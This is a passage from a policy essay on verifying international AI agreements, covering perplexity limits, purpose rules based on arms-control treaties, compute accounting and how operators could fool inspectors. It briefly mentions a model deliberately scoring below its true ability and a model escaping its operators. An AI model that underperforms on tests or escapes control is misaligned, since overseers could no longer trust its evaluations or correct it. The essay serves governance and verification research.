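where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last term is for the *N*th token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Since lower scores are better, a limit on ability would be a floor, and no developer could train a model that scored below it. The parties would have to fix the text as well, and keep it secret, because scores differ from one text to another and a model predicts a text better after training on it.

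In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI proposed a series of perplexity-based limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

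Perplexity limits have an advantage: unlike FLOP limits, they don't loosen as training methods improve, because the improvement shows up in the model's score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure among several, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

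But loss describes a model after pretraining, the long first round in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan points out that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer whose model had reached the loss floor could stop pretraining and use its remaining chips for that later stage, much as the navies put their money into cruisers. It could also cheat less visibly by leaving sports reports and gossip out of the training data, since the model might then score worse on general text while remaining just as good at programming.

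Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an idea of how much progress would continue under a perplexity floor. He studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, and measured their ability with an index from Epoch AI. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If that applied everywhere, a year's progress would take about two years under the limit, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the interval. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to the closed models of the leading companies, especially since a limit would give them a new reason to improve the later stages of training. Still, the estimate suggests that ability would keep improving even if perplexity were fixed.

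OpenAI's scheme is also less of a fixed limit than it looks. Its second principle is that moving past each threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A laboratory would have to stop at a set perplexity and make its case, and somebody would then have to decide whether the case was good enough. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is also a judgement about evidence. The proposal is therefore partly a justification rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves the standard of proof open. It has not yet set the first limit, and it specifies no checker or penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because a number could still be set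 for the threshold, but until then there is no limit to measure a model against.

Removing the second principle would produce a true fixed limit. The parties would then need to renegotiate the treaty to go beyond it.

### Harmless large runs and dangerous small ones

Suppose an agreement limits training to 10^25 FLOP. A weather service that wants to use three times as much to train a model on a century of atmospheric records must give up the project. A military laboratory can use 10^22 FLOP to train an existing model to find flaws in the control software of power stations without breaking any rule. A lower limit would catch more laboratories like this one but also many more weather services, and a higher limit would catch fewer of both. No single limit can allow the first project and stop the second, because the relevant difference between them is their purpose.

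A rule on inputs would only partly help with the military laboratory. Harack and colleagues warn that a model might acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data, since widely known science may be enough for it to work out the rest. A limit on measured ability can apply only once there is a model to test, and the model may score below its true ability, either because its developer arranged this or because it learned to do so in training.

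Supporters of fixed limits can answer that the errors are at least predictable. Every state knows in advance what it may do, and no reviewer can favour one state over another. An exception for weather models would revive the argument about a model's purpose, as the exception for medical technology does in the MIRI draft. Supporters can add that states often set arbitrary limits, such as speed limits. These restrict some safe drivers and allow some dangerous ones, but few people would rather have drivers justify each journey.

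How well a fixed limit works depends on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. If the worry is that people will lose control of a very capable general system, the purpose of the training run hardly matters, because a model that escapes its operators is no safer for having been built to translate. The size of the run or the ability of the model then roughly measures the danger. If the worry is that a state will build a tool for cyberattacks or new pathogens, purpose is most of what separates a forbidden run from a permitted one, and a limit on size doesn't capture that difference. Many proposals cite both dangers but adopt a rule that suits only one.

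### Declaring everything and explaining on request

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans by purpose, as the biological treaty does, but also relies on counting. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities consistent with that use. Inspectors start with lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what a state must declare, rather than with questions about intentions. The treaty then has three stages, and a state has to explain itself more fully at each.

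The routine stage consists of declarations and visits to check them. According to the American Chemical Society, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. They visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. These visits are cooperative. The team compares the site with its declaration and accuses nobody. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations had still not arrived, and the United States was late with its industry declaration. Trapp attributes many of the delays to weak administration and ignorance of the rules, which is a reason to doubt that every state would declare its training runs promptly.

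Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that thinks something looks wrong can ask another for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council. The questioned state has ten days to answer. The council can mediate or set up a group of experts. A state under suspicion can also ask the council to help resolve doubts about its own compliance.

The last stage is the challenge inspection. Any party may demand one at any site in another party's territory, declared or undeclared, and the challenged state has no right to refuse. Only the council can stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The challenger must supply the information behind its concern, and Article IX then obliges the inspected state to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". Inspectors report what they find,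 and the council judges it.

An AI agreement could copy this closely. Each state would declare the details of every training run above a threshold, and most runs would proceed without further questions. If a rival asked about a run, the state would explain it. If the explanation did not satisfy the rival, inspectors would visit under "managed access" rules, which let the host protect unrelated secrets.

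This arrangement gives something to both of the other camps and directs reviewers' time to the runs that raise doubts. Supporters of affirmative justification get a complete register of large runs and states that must defend their runs when challenged, but they must accept that a run may start before anyone has examined it. Supporters of fixed limits get a routine based on checkable facts, without a bureaucracy that reviews hundreds of justifications for projects such as translation software, but they must accept that a run's purpose will sometimes decide whether it is allowed.

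A state needs some reason to suspect a training run before it will challenge it, though. A chemical plant's equipment and tonnage give an inspector clues about what it makes, but a declaration of 20,000 chips for ninety days looks the same whether the model will design drugs or attack computer networks. A challenge about purpose would therefore usually rest on leaks or espionage, and a government may keep quiet to protect its source. The challenge must also come soon after training begins, or even a ten-day deadline for an answer will be too long for a twelve-week run.

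### A power nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although some states accused others of violating it. The United States repeatedly accused Iran, which denied the accusations, but never asked for an inspection. Cuba accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

Syria was the hardest test. It joined the convention in 2013, after an investigation had confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, against Ghouta, near Damascus. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks and growing doubts about whether Syria had declared everything. According to Trapp, states still hesitated to demand an inspection. They seem to have feared the political risk and the possibility that a failed first attempt would discredit the procedure. In September 2013 the OPCW's council had created an easier option by telling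 inspectors to visit any site that a party linked to the Syrian programme. The council could not block such a visit, but no party used this option either.

The OPCW's director-general instead set up two special missions with the Syrian government's consent. These had some value because they got investigators working while the formal route went unused. But the parties had not negotiated terms of reference, so the missions depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and opponents could accuse them of bias. After a joint investigation with the United Nations blamed Syrian forces for some of the attacks, Russia vetoed its renewal and the OPCW council failed to agree on a response.

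*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have demanded an inspection after the attack on Douma in April 2018. The coalition launched air strikes a week later, and the article questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have settled what that site was for. The governments bombed a suspected site after being unwilling to use the treaty's procedure for inspecting it.

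Some defenders of challenge inspections would say that the threat alone deters cheating, so their disuse proves little. The threat may deter some cheating, but its effect depends heavily on whether states expect their rivals to act. Suppose a state gains 10 units from a forbidden run if it escapes detection and loses 40 if it is caught. On average, it gains from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 20 percent. Suppose also that rivals would suspect the run 80 percent of the time and that an inspection would find proof in 70 percent of cases. If suspicious rivals always issued a challenge, the chance of detection would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. To deter the state, they must issue one at least 36 percent of the time. If they do so only 5 percent of the time, the chance of detection falls below 3 percent, and even inspectors who always found proof would raise it only to 4 percent.

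States could be more afraid to challenge each other over AI, since the most likely challenger and the most likely target are the United States and China, and each could answer a challenge with one of its own. An inspectorate also needs enough funding to respond to a challenge. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid.

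### Russia's complaint under the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the opposite danger, a challenge that many states regard as propaganda. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in laboratories in Ukraine, which both governments denied. Russia first called a formal meeting of the parties under Article V, the consultation clause. They met in Geneva in August and September and reached no agreement. In October Russia lodged a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI, the first in the treaty's history, and proposed a commission to investigate. Russia and China voted for the commission on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

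The two treaties differ in which side needs the votes. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, so the accuser has to win a vote before any investigation begins. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority votes to stop it. Under that rule, blocking the investigation Russia wanted would have taken twelve of the Council's fifteen votes, and Russia's opponents had three, so it would have gone ahead.

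If the complaint was baseless, it shows a drawback of the chemical treaty's rule, under which such a complaint could lead to an unnecessary inspection. The treaty does require parties to refrain from unfounded requests, and its council can consider making an abusive challenger pay for the inspection. The chemical treaty's rule still seems the better choice for AI. An unnecessary visit to a data centre would be a nuisance and might leak secrets, but under the biological treaty's rule, a permanent member of the Security Council could block any investigation of itself. Most frontier training takes place in two of the permanent members, the United States and China.

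An agreement could also avoid the insult of singling out a state by choosing some runs for explanation at random. Trapp notes that routine chemical inspections work more like statistical spot checks than strict accounting. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly select one in five declared runs by lot and require a full explanation of each. A state that hid a forbidden purpose behind three declared runs would have a 49 percent chance of having to explain at least one (1 − 0.8³), without any rival having to accuse it. States could still challenge runs in special cases. However, some states would have to justify runs that nobody suspected, which brings the scheme a step closer to affirmative justification.

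### Is arms control the wrong model?

Some critics reject all these precedents. They argue that a missile has one use while a large AI model has thousands, so a rule made for weapons would hold back medicine and industry to prevent a few bad uses. Biological weapons were also unusually easy for states to give up. Harack and colleagues observe that the great powers accepted a treaty without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. An agreement on chemical weapons took decades because states would not sign until they had solved the problem of verification. Few governments think AI matters as little as biological weapons, and AI may advance too quickly for decades of talks.

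The reply is that chemistry is a general-purpose technology too. Its raw materials go into plastics, medicines and fertiliser, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets that industry operate while subjecting part of it to inspection. Chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, is not on any of the convention's schedules, but attackers used it as a weapon in Syria. The convention did not restrict ordinary trade in chlorine, yet its ban covered the attacks because it applies to any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. An AI agreement could likewise leave ordinary models alone and require declarations only for a small number of very large training runs.

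This answers the claim that arms control cannot coexist with a useful industry. It is a weaker answer to the point about stakes, since no state expected to win a war or lead the world economy with chlorine. The example is also a problem for supporters of fixed limits, because a treaty that consisted only of lists and quantities would not have covered the chlorine attacks. The purpose clause made the attacks a violation, but it did not prevent them, and the parties could not agree on how to respond.

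## Can a state prove that a run has no forbidden purpose?

Under any rule about purpose, an honest state may have to prove that something is not happening. Harack and colleagues point out that this is harder than proving that something is happening. A state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but to prove it has none, it would have to account for every building, shipment and team of engineers that might be hiding one. Similarly, a government can show inspectors a training run and the people working on it, but it can hardly show them that no other team exists.

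Some negatives are easy to prove. Anyone can prove that a drawer contains no scissors by emptying it. The difficulty grows with the number of places to look, and a country has a great many. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors start from declarations, which are limited in number and contain concrete claims that someone can check. They look separately for omissions and contradictions. They also count an input that every violation needs, because a state cannot use the same unit of it twice. For AI, the obvious input is computing chips.

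South Africa and Iraq each had to persuade inspectors that they no longer held weapons they had secretly destroyed. South Africa succeeded and Iraq failed, although the main claim was true in both cases.

### Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. Inspectors destroyed a great deal, but they also found that Iraqi declarations labelled "full, final and complete" were often inaccurate or incomplete. They left in December 1998 with many questions open. A new UN team, UNMOVIC, began work under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix in November 2002, after almost four years without inspections and while the United States was threatening war.

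Iraq said it had no such weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*, Blix told the Council that his inspectors would assume the weapons existed unless Iraq could prove otherwise. Making mustard gas, he said, "is not exactly the same as production of marmalade", and he expected those who made it to have kept records.

Iraq delivered a weapons declaration of some 12,000 pages on 7 December 2002, most of it reprinted from earlier documents. Blix (2002), in *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19*, reported that his team could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statements. In most of the open cases, nothing contradicted Iraq's account, but Iraq had supplied no evidence for it. For example, Iraq said it had lost 550 mustard gas shells after the Gulf War.

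On 9 January 2003 Blix told the Council that inspectors could not close a file on the grounds that Iraq "cannot prove the negative". In such cases they had to conclude that the item's absence was "not assured". The British Iraq Inquiry quotes these remarks in *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, gave a fuller account on 27 January. His teams had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Iraq had let them in everywhere, with one delay. But this access did not establish what had happened to the old weapons. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction. It had also left out of its declaration some 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough to make about 5,000 more litres. Iraq had declared that it used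 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded only 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq named some 400 people who had worked on the programmes, while earlier inspectors knew of more than 3,500.

Evidence of a breach was much easier to find. Iraq itself declared that one of its missiles had flown 183 kilometres, when the limit was 150.

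Iraqi officials asked for a presumption of innocence. Blix replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that the weapons existed nor that they didn't. This was milder than the position the newspaper had reported in November, but it made little practical difference. Without evidence either way, the files stayed open, and governments that favoured war treated them as a case against Iraq.

After the invasion began in March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles, only some old chemical shells. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons by 1992. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to restart some of this work once sanctions ended.

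Iraq couldn't clear itself partly because it had destroyed weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present, and the best evidence with them. Saddam also feared what inspectors might learn about the people and places that protected him. According to research by Gregory Koblentz, cited by Harack and colleagues, he obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because foreign powers could have used such information to attack his regime. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer adds that every admission about the past showed that earlier declarations had been false, and so invited more suspicion and perhaps more punishment. The leadership also had trouble making its own officials cooperate after they had spent years hiding things.

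Opponents of affirmative justification can fairly cite Iraq as an innocent state that could not meet the burden of proof. Supporters can answer that Iraq had lied for years and undermined its own defence. Both are right, but the worst mistake came after the inspectors had reported, when "not assured" was taken as proof that the weapons existed. The phrase accurately described the evidence, and Blix said that it did not mean Iraq had the weapons. When the burden of proof decides the outcome, the penalty matters a great deal, because an innocent state that loses permission for one training run suffers a far smaller injustice than one that is invaded.

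### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but it did not admit this until March 1993. Like Iraq, it had disposed of its weapons with no inspectors present, and it had also destroyed the designs. Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, reported in 1993 that it had found no indication that South Africa's inventory was incomplete.

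Blix, who ran the IAEA when it inspected South Africa, contrasted that country with Iraq in his January 2003 briefing. He said South Africa had decided on its own to give up its weapons and welcomed inspection as a way to create confidence, while Iraq had never really accepted disarmament. Their attitudes explain much of the difference between the two cases, because a government that wants inspectors to succeed will look for missing records and tell its engineers to talk.

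But the inspectors in South Africa also had uranium to measure. The uranium for the bombs came from a single enrichment plant whose operating records survived, so inspectors could compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. Their first calculations didn't balance, so they worked through years of records until they were satisfied. A hidden bomb would have shown up as missing uranium. UNMOVIC tried something similar with growth medium in Iraq, but laboratories and hospitals also use it, and a small culture of anthrax can be grown into a large one.

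A state could also meet the standard of proof, because "no indication that the inventory was incomplete" is weaker than "proof that nothing remains". South Africa got the benefit of the remaining doubt because its account could be tested and held up.

Chips are more like uranium than anthrax because a few factories make them, they are expensive, and inspectors can count them. An important difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium years later, while computing leaves no material to weigh. If a data centre has run for a year without trustworthy logs, its owner may be unable to show what it did, even if the owner wants to. Data centres therefore have to start keeping records before anyone has a reason to ask for them.

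### Three different negatives

A state might have to deny that a run has a forbidden aim, that the model has a forbidden ability, or that another run exists. Checking for the ability requires testing the model, because counting chips cannot show what a model can do. The other two denials are closer to what inspectors examined in Iraq and South Africa.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification similarly. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips are real and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker.

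### Signs of what a run is for

Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty judge a chemical's purpose by its type and quantity. For a training run, reviewers could compare the quantity of computation with the amount needed to train earlier models for the same job. They would have to judge the run's "type" from the material used to train the model.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against specialised military models could limit the use of weapons data in training. To test a state's description of its training data, reviewers could compare how often words or symbols appear with what is normal for that kind of data. They could also pick passages at random and ask where each came from, have another AI model read the data, or measure how well a model trained on ordinary text predicts it.

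These checks can show what most of the data is, which may not be enough. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify compliance with a rule that covers 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily with one that covers all of it. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the other 10 percent is a trillion tokens, far more than in all the scientific papers ever published on dangerous pathogens. A developer could also disguise forbidden data, for example by encoding genetic sequences as something else.

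**Reinforcement learning tasks** are probably more revealing, because the developer has to specify what counts as success. A developer training a model to break into power station control systems needs many practice versions of those systems and a program that scores each attempt. The developer would struggle to pass these off as material for a translation tool, but could more easily pass them off as defensive work, since a company that repairs these systems also wants a model that can find their flaws. Reviewers would have to check whether the model scored points for repairing flaws or for exploiting them, though some legitimate defenders train for both.

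The tests a developer runs during training are another clue to its purpose, because developers measure what they care about. But a careful developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon so that it can remove that ability, while a weapons laboratory would run the same test hoping for a high score. They differ in how they respond to the results. If each new version scores higher and the developer keeps going, the ability starts to look like a goal of the training.

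A deployment plan is the weakest of these signs, because a government can change it once training is over. Reviewers can at least confirm contracts with hospitals or a trial with named doctors, but these don't rule out a second customer.

All these signs are more useful for showing that a run has a forbidden purpose than for ruling one out. Thousands of tasks that reward a model for attacking power stations would be strong evidence of a forbidden aim, but their absence is only weak evidence of a permitted one, since a state that planned a violation would keep such tasks out of the declared run. It could train a general model openly and add the dangerous specialisation later, somewhere else, with far less computation. If the treaty accepted any peaceful justification, however minor, even a badly disguised run might pass.

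So a state can defend the purpose of its declared run convincingly only if it can also account for its remaining chips.

### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how compute accounting might work. Each data centre would keep a register assigning its chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) to declared tasks, and inspectors would check that it is correct.

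A dishonest operator has two obvious ways to make the register balance, and inspectors need a different check for each. The operator can invent work, or it can exaggerate how long real work took.

To catch invented work, they could re-run part of it:

1. During training, the operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between copies.
2. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some of these intervals at random.
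3. A data centre that both sides trust starts from the saved copy and repeats the computation.
4. If the result closely matches the next saved copy, the inspectors accept that the work took place. They can't always expect an exact match, because small numerical differences can arise when chips repeat a calculation.

The operator cannot know which intervals the inspectors will choose, so it has to be ready to defend them all. The main drawback is that the trusted data centre must handle the code and the model, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets.

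Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also fool inspectors who re-run the training by writing code that merely loads a ready-made result hidden in the data. The repeat would then match perfectly even though the training had never been done. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring the code to follow the ordinary structure of training, in which the program measures an error and uses it to adjust the parameters. But Baker and colleagues still list reliable tests for such code and data among the unsolved research problems.

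It is harder to catch an operator exaggerating how long the work took, because the work itself is genuine and a re-run will confirm that. The share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work can vary from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task and how well the engineers wrote the software. An operator could report a slow program and secretly run a fast one, leaving chips free for something else.

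Baker and colleagues offer three approaches to this problem. The simplest is for inspectors to count the hours when the chips are active and assume that the declared work ran about as efficiently as such work can:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × best plausible utilisation)

Anything above that total needs an explanation. Alternatively, they could use electricity use to estimate how many operations the chips performed. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the task and the temperature, and chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Finally, they could record the pattern of power use that a declared task normally produces and look for departures from it.

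*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested methods of classifying computations against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have since begun such tests. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current supplied to one chip running a small model. A program that had learned only the patterns of the declared work detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in that work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

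That result is encouraging for a single chip. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would need some way to combine the signals. Kimpson also found that the method could fail without warning. If the operator secretly ran training while the inspectors were recording the normal pattern, the program could learn to treat training as normal.

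Inspectors could also monitor the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all of it. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. This makes it hard to falsify the record afterwards, which is what a state needs if it wants to clear itself. The method does not cover chips that the state has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to break down as compute limits fall.

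### How accurate the accounts must be

A state with 100,000 declared chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so each chip would contribute about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The table shows how much of this stock a hidden run would need. The last column gives the number of intervals inspectors would have to re-run for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is false. This number is based on three assumptions: the operator covers up the hidden run with invented work, all intervals are the same size, and false intervals always fail the check. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

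| Size of hidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of the stock | Intervals to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | 0.3% | about 930 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | 3% | about 92 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | 32% | 8 |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would be hard to hide in this stock, because the operator would have to falsify almost a third of its records, and inspectors who re-ran eight intervals would probably notice. To detect a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training, inspectors would need accounts accurate to within about 0.3 percent.

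Ordinary uncertainty about efficiency is much larger than that. If the operator claims that its programs reach 35 percent of the chips' rated speed when they really reach 40 percent, it frees an eighth of its chips, or 12,500. In ninety days, those could perform almost 4 × 10^25 operations, which is enough for 38 hidden runs of 10^24 FLOP but less than half of what one run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

Inspectors can guard against this by assuming that the operator is more efficient than it claims, but then an honest state can fail the inspection. Suppose the inspectors assume 45 percent efficiency and an honest operator reaches only 40. About 11 percent of its chip-hours will have no explanation. That is too little for a forbidden run if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, so the state still passes, but it fails if the limit is 10^24. It is then much like Iraq, innocent but unable to explain a gap in its records.

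Baker and colleagues cite a report from Meta that the speed of one large training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because temperature affected the chips. Inspectors could correct for a known effect like this, but without correction it is several times larger than the whole margin for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The comfortable figure for 10^26 also depends on how many chips a state owns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A state that owned 5 million chips of the kind in the example would need only 0.6 percent of them for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. An 11 percent gap would be enough for 17 such runs. Large AI powers, whose promises matter most, would therefore need very accurate accounts even under a generous limit.

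Small gaps add up over time. A state with 100,000 chips that leaves 0.3 percent of its chip-hours unexplained in one quarter may be making an honest error, but the same 300 chips could perform almost 4 × 10^24 operations in a year. Inspectors would have to total the gaps over the life of the agreement instead of starting again each quarter. They would also have to count different kinds of gaps together, because a state could combine some unexplained time at a declared site with a few undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the size of run that the agreement forbids.

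Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification, but only for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A 320-chip run falls below that scale, and they warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants both a very low limit and a burden of proof on the state, because the lower the limit, the more often an honest state will be unable to show that it has complied.

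In addition to the accounts, Scher and colleagues' draft would require inspectors, cameras and sensors at every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, and would let the parties restrict how the chips exchange data. If inspectors still could not be sure what some chips were doing, the state would have to switch those chips off and let others verify that they stayed off. The state would still bear the burden of proof, but it could meet that burden by switching the chips off, because a chip's lack of power is one of the few negatives that an inspector can confirm by looking.

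Switching off chips that run hospital software or a country's banks would be disruptive, so a state would want to know in advance how many chip-hours it could leave unaccounted for before this happened. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, and designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much. An AI agreement could set a similar figure in chip-hours. For gaps above it, Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, closer inspection, a temporary pause at the data centre and partial penalties.

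## What a justification would reveal to rivals

A state that wants to show what a training run is for, and that no other run is under way elsewhere, has to open files that its rivals would very much want to read. A serious justification would contain at least the first five items in this table. The MIRI draft treaty would add the sixth.

| Part of the file | What an outsider could learn | Who would gain most |
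|---|---|---|
| Training code | Methods that get more ability from the same chips | Competing firms and the governments behind them |
| Architecture (the design of the network) | Which designs work at large scale, and which costly experiments to skip | Competing firms |
| Training data | Good sources and mixtures; in a military run, what the state's sensors can detect | Competing firms, rival militaries |
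| Test results | What the model does badly and how its safeguards fail | Attackers, rival militaries |
| Intended uses | Plans, and the gaps that the state hopes to fill | Rival states |
| Saved copies of the model | The product itself | Thieves of every kind |

A thief who copies the finished model can use it at once, without understanding how it works. Code and architecture help only an organisation that has its own chips, but they may help it a lot. If a competitor with 100,000 chips learns a method that cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a third, it can train as if it had 150,000. Such a leak would also weaken the agreement, because under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, everyone who learned the method could legally train a model that used to need 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

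Rivals probably already know some of what a justification would reveal. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand the general technical measures already, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. But a reviewer can't judge a particular run from industry-wide figures, and the details that would persuade a sceptic are mostly ones that competitors don't have.

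### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that a state can remove this fear by letting the other side inspect it. But inspectors also see other things, some of which might help their government win a war or an arms race.

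In one model of arms control, one state may arm and the other watches. For an agreement to work, the watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other prefers to comply. But it must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping its word.

The first requirement sets a minimum for the chance of detection. Leaving out the model's discount for later gains and losses, cheating does not pay if

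[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better success is than punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. In the model, everyone finds out about a programme once it succeeds, so even a successful cheater loses the reward.

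Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. The right-hand side is 5, so *τ* must be at least 37.5 percent. If satellites and spies can achieve that rate of detection, the agreement needs no inspectors. If they can't, the outcome depends on how much access the arming state can safely allow. If it can allow enough for a 50 percent chance of detection, any level of access that gives a chance between 37.5 and 50 percent will work. If it can allow only enough for 30 percent, there is no agreement, although both sides would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

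Coe and Vaynman tested this against the records of three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They looked at what officials thought they could detect from outside and what those officials feared inspectors would see.

Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because airliner factories could soon make bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw how low Britain's stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

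In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

The Cold War offers the most useful comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed, and then succeeded, in reaching an agreement on the same missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but had different warheads. In the second round of talks, the United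 States asked for access to a single factory and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

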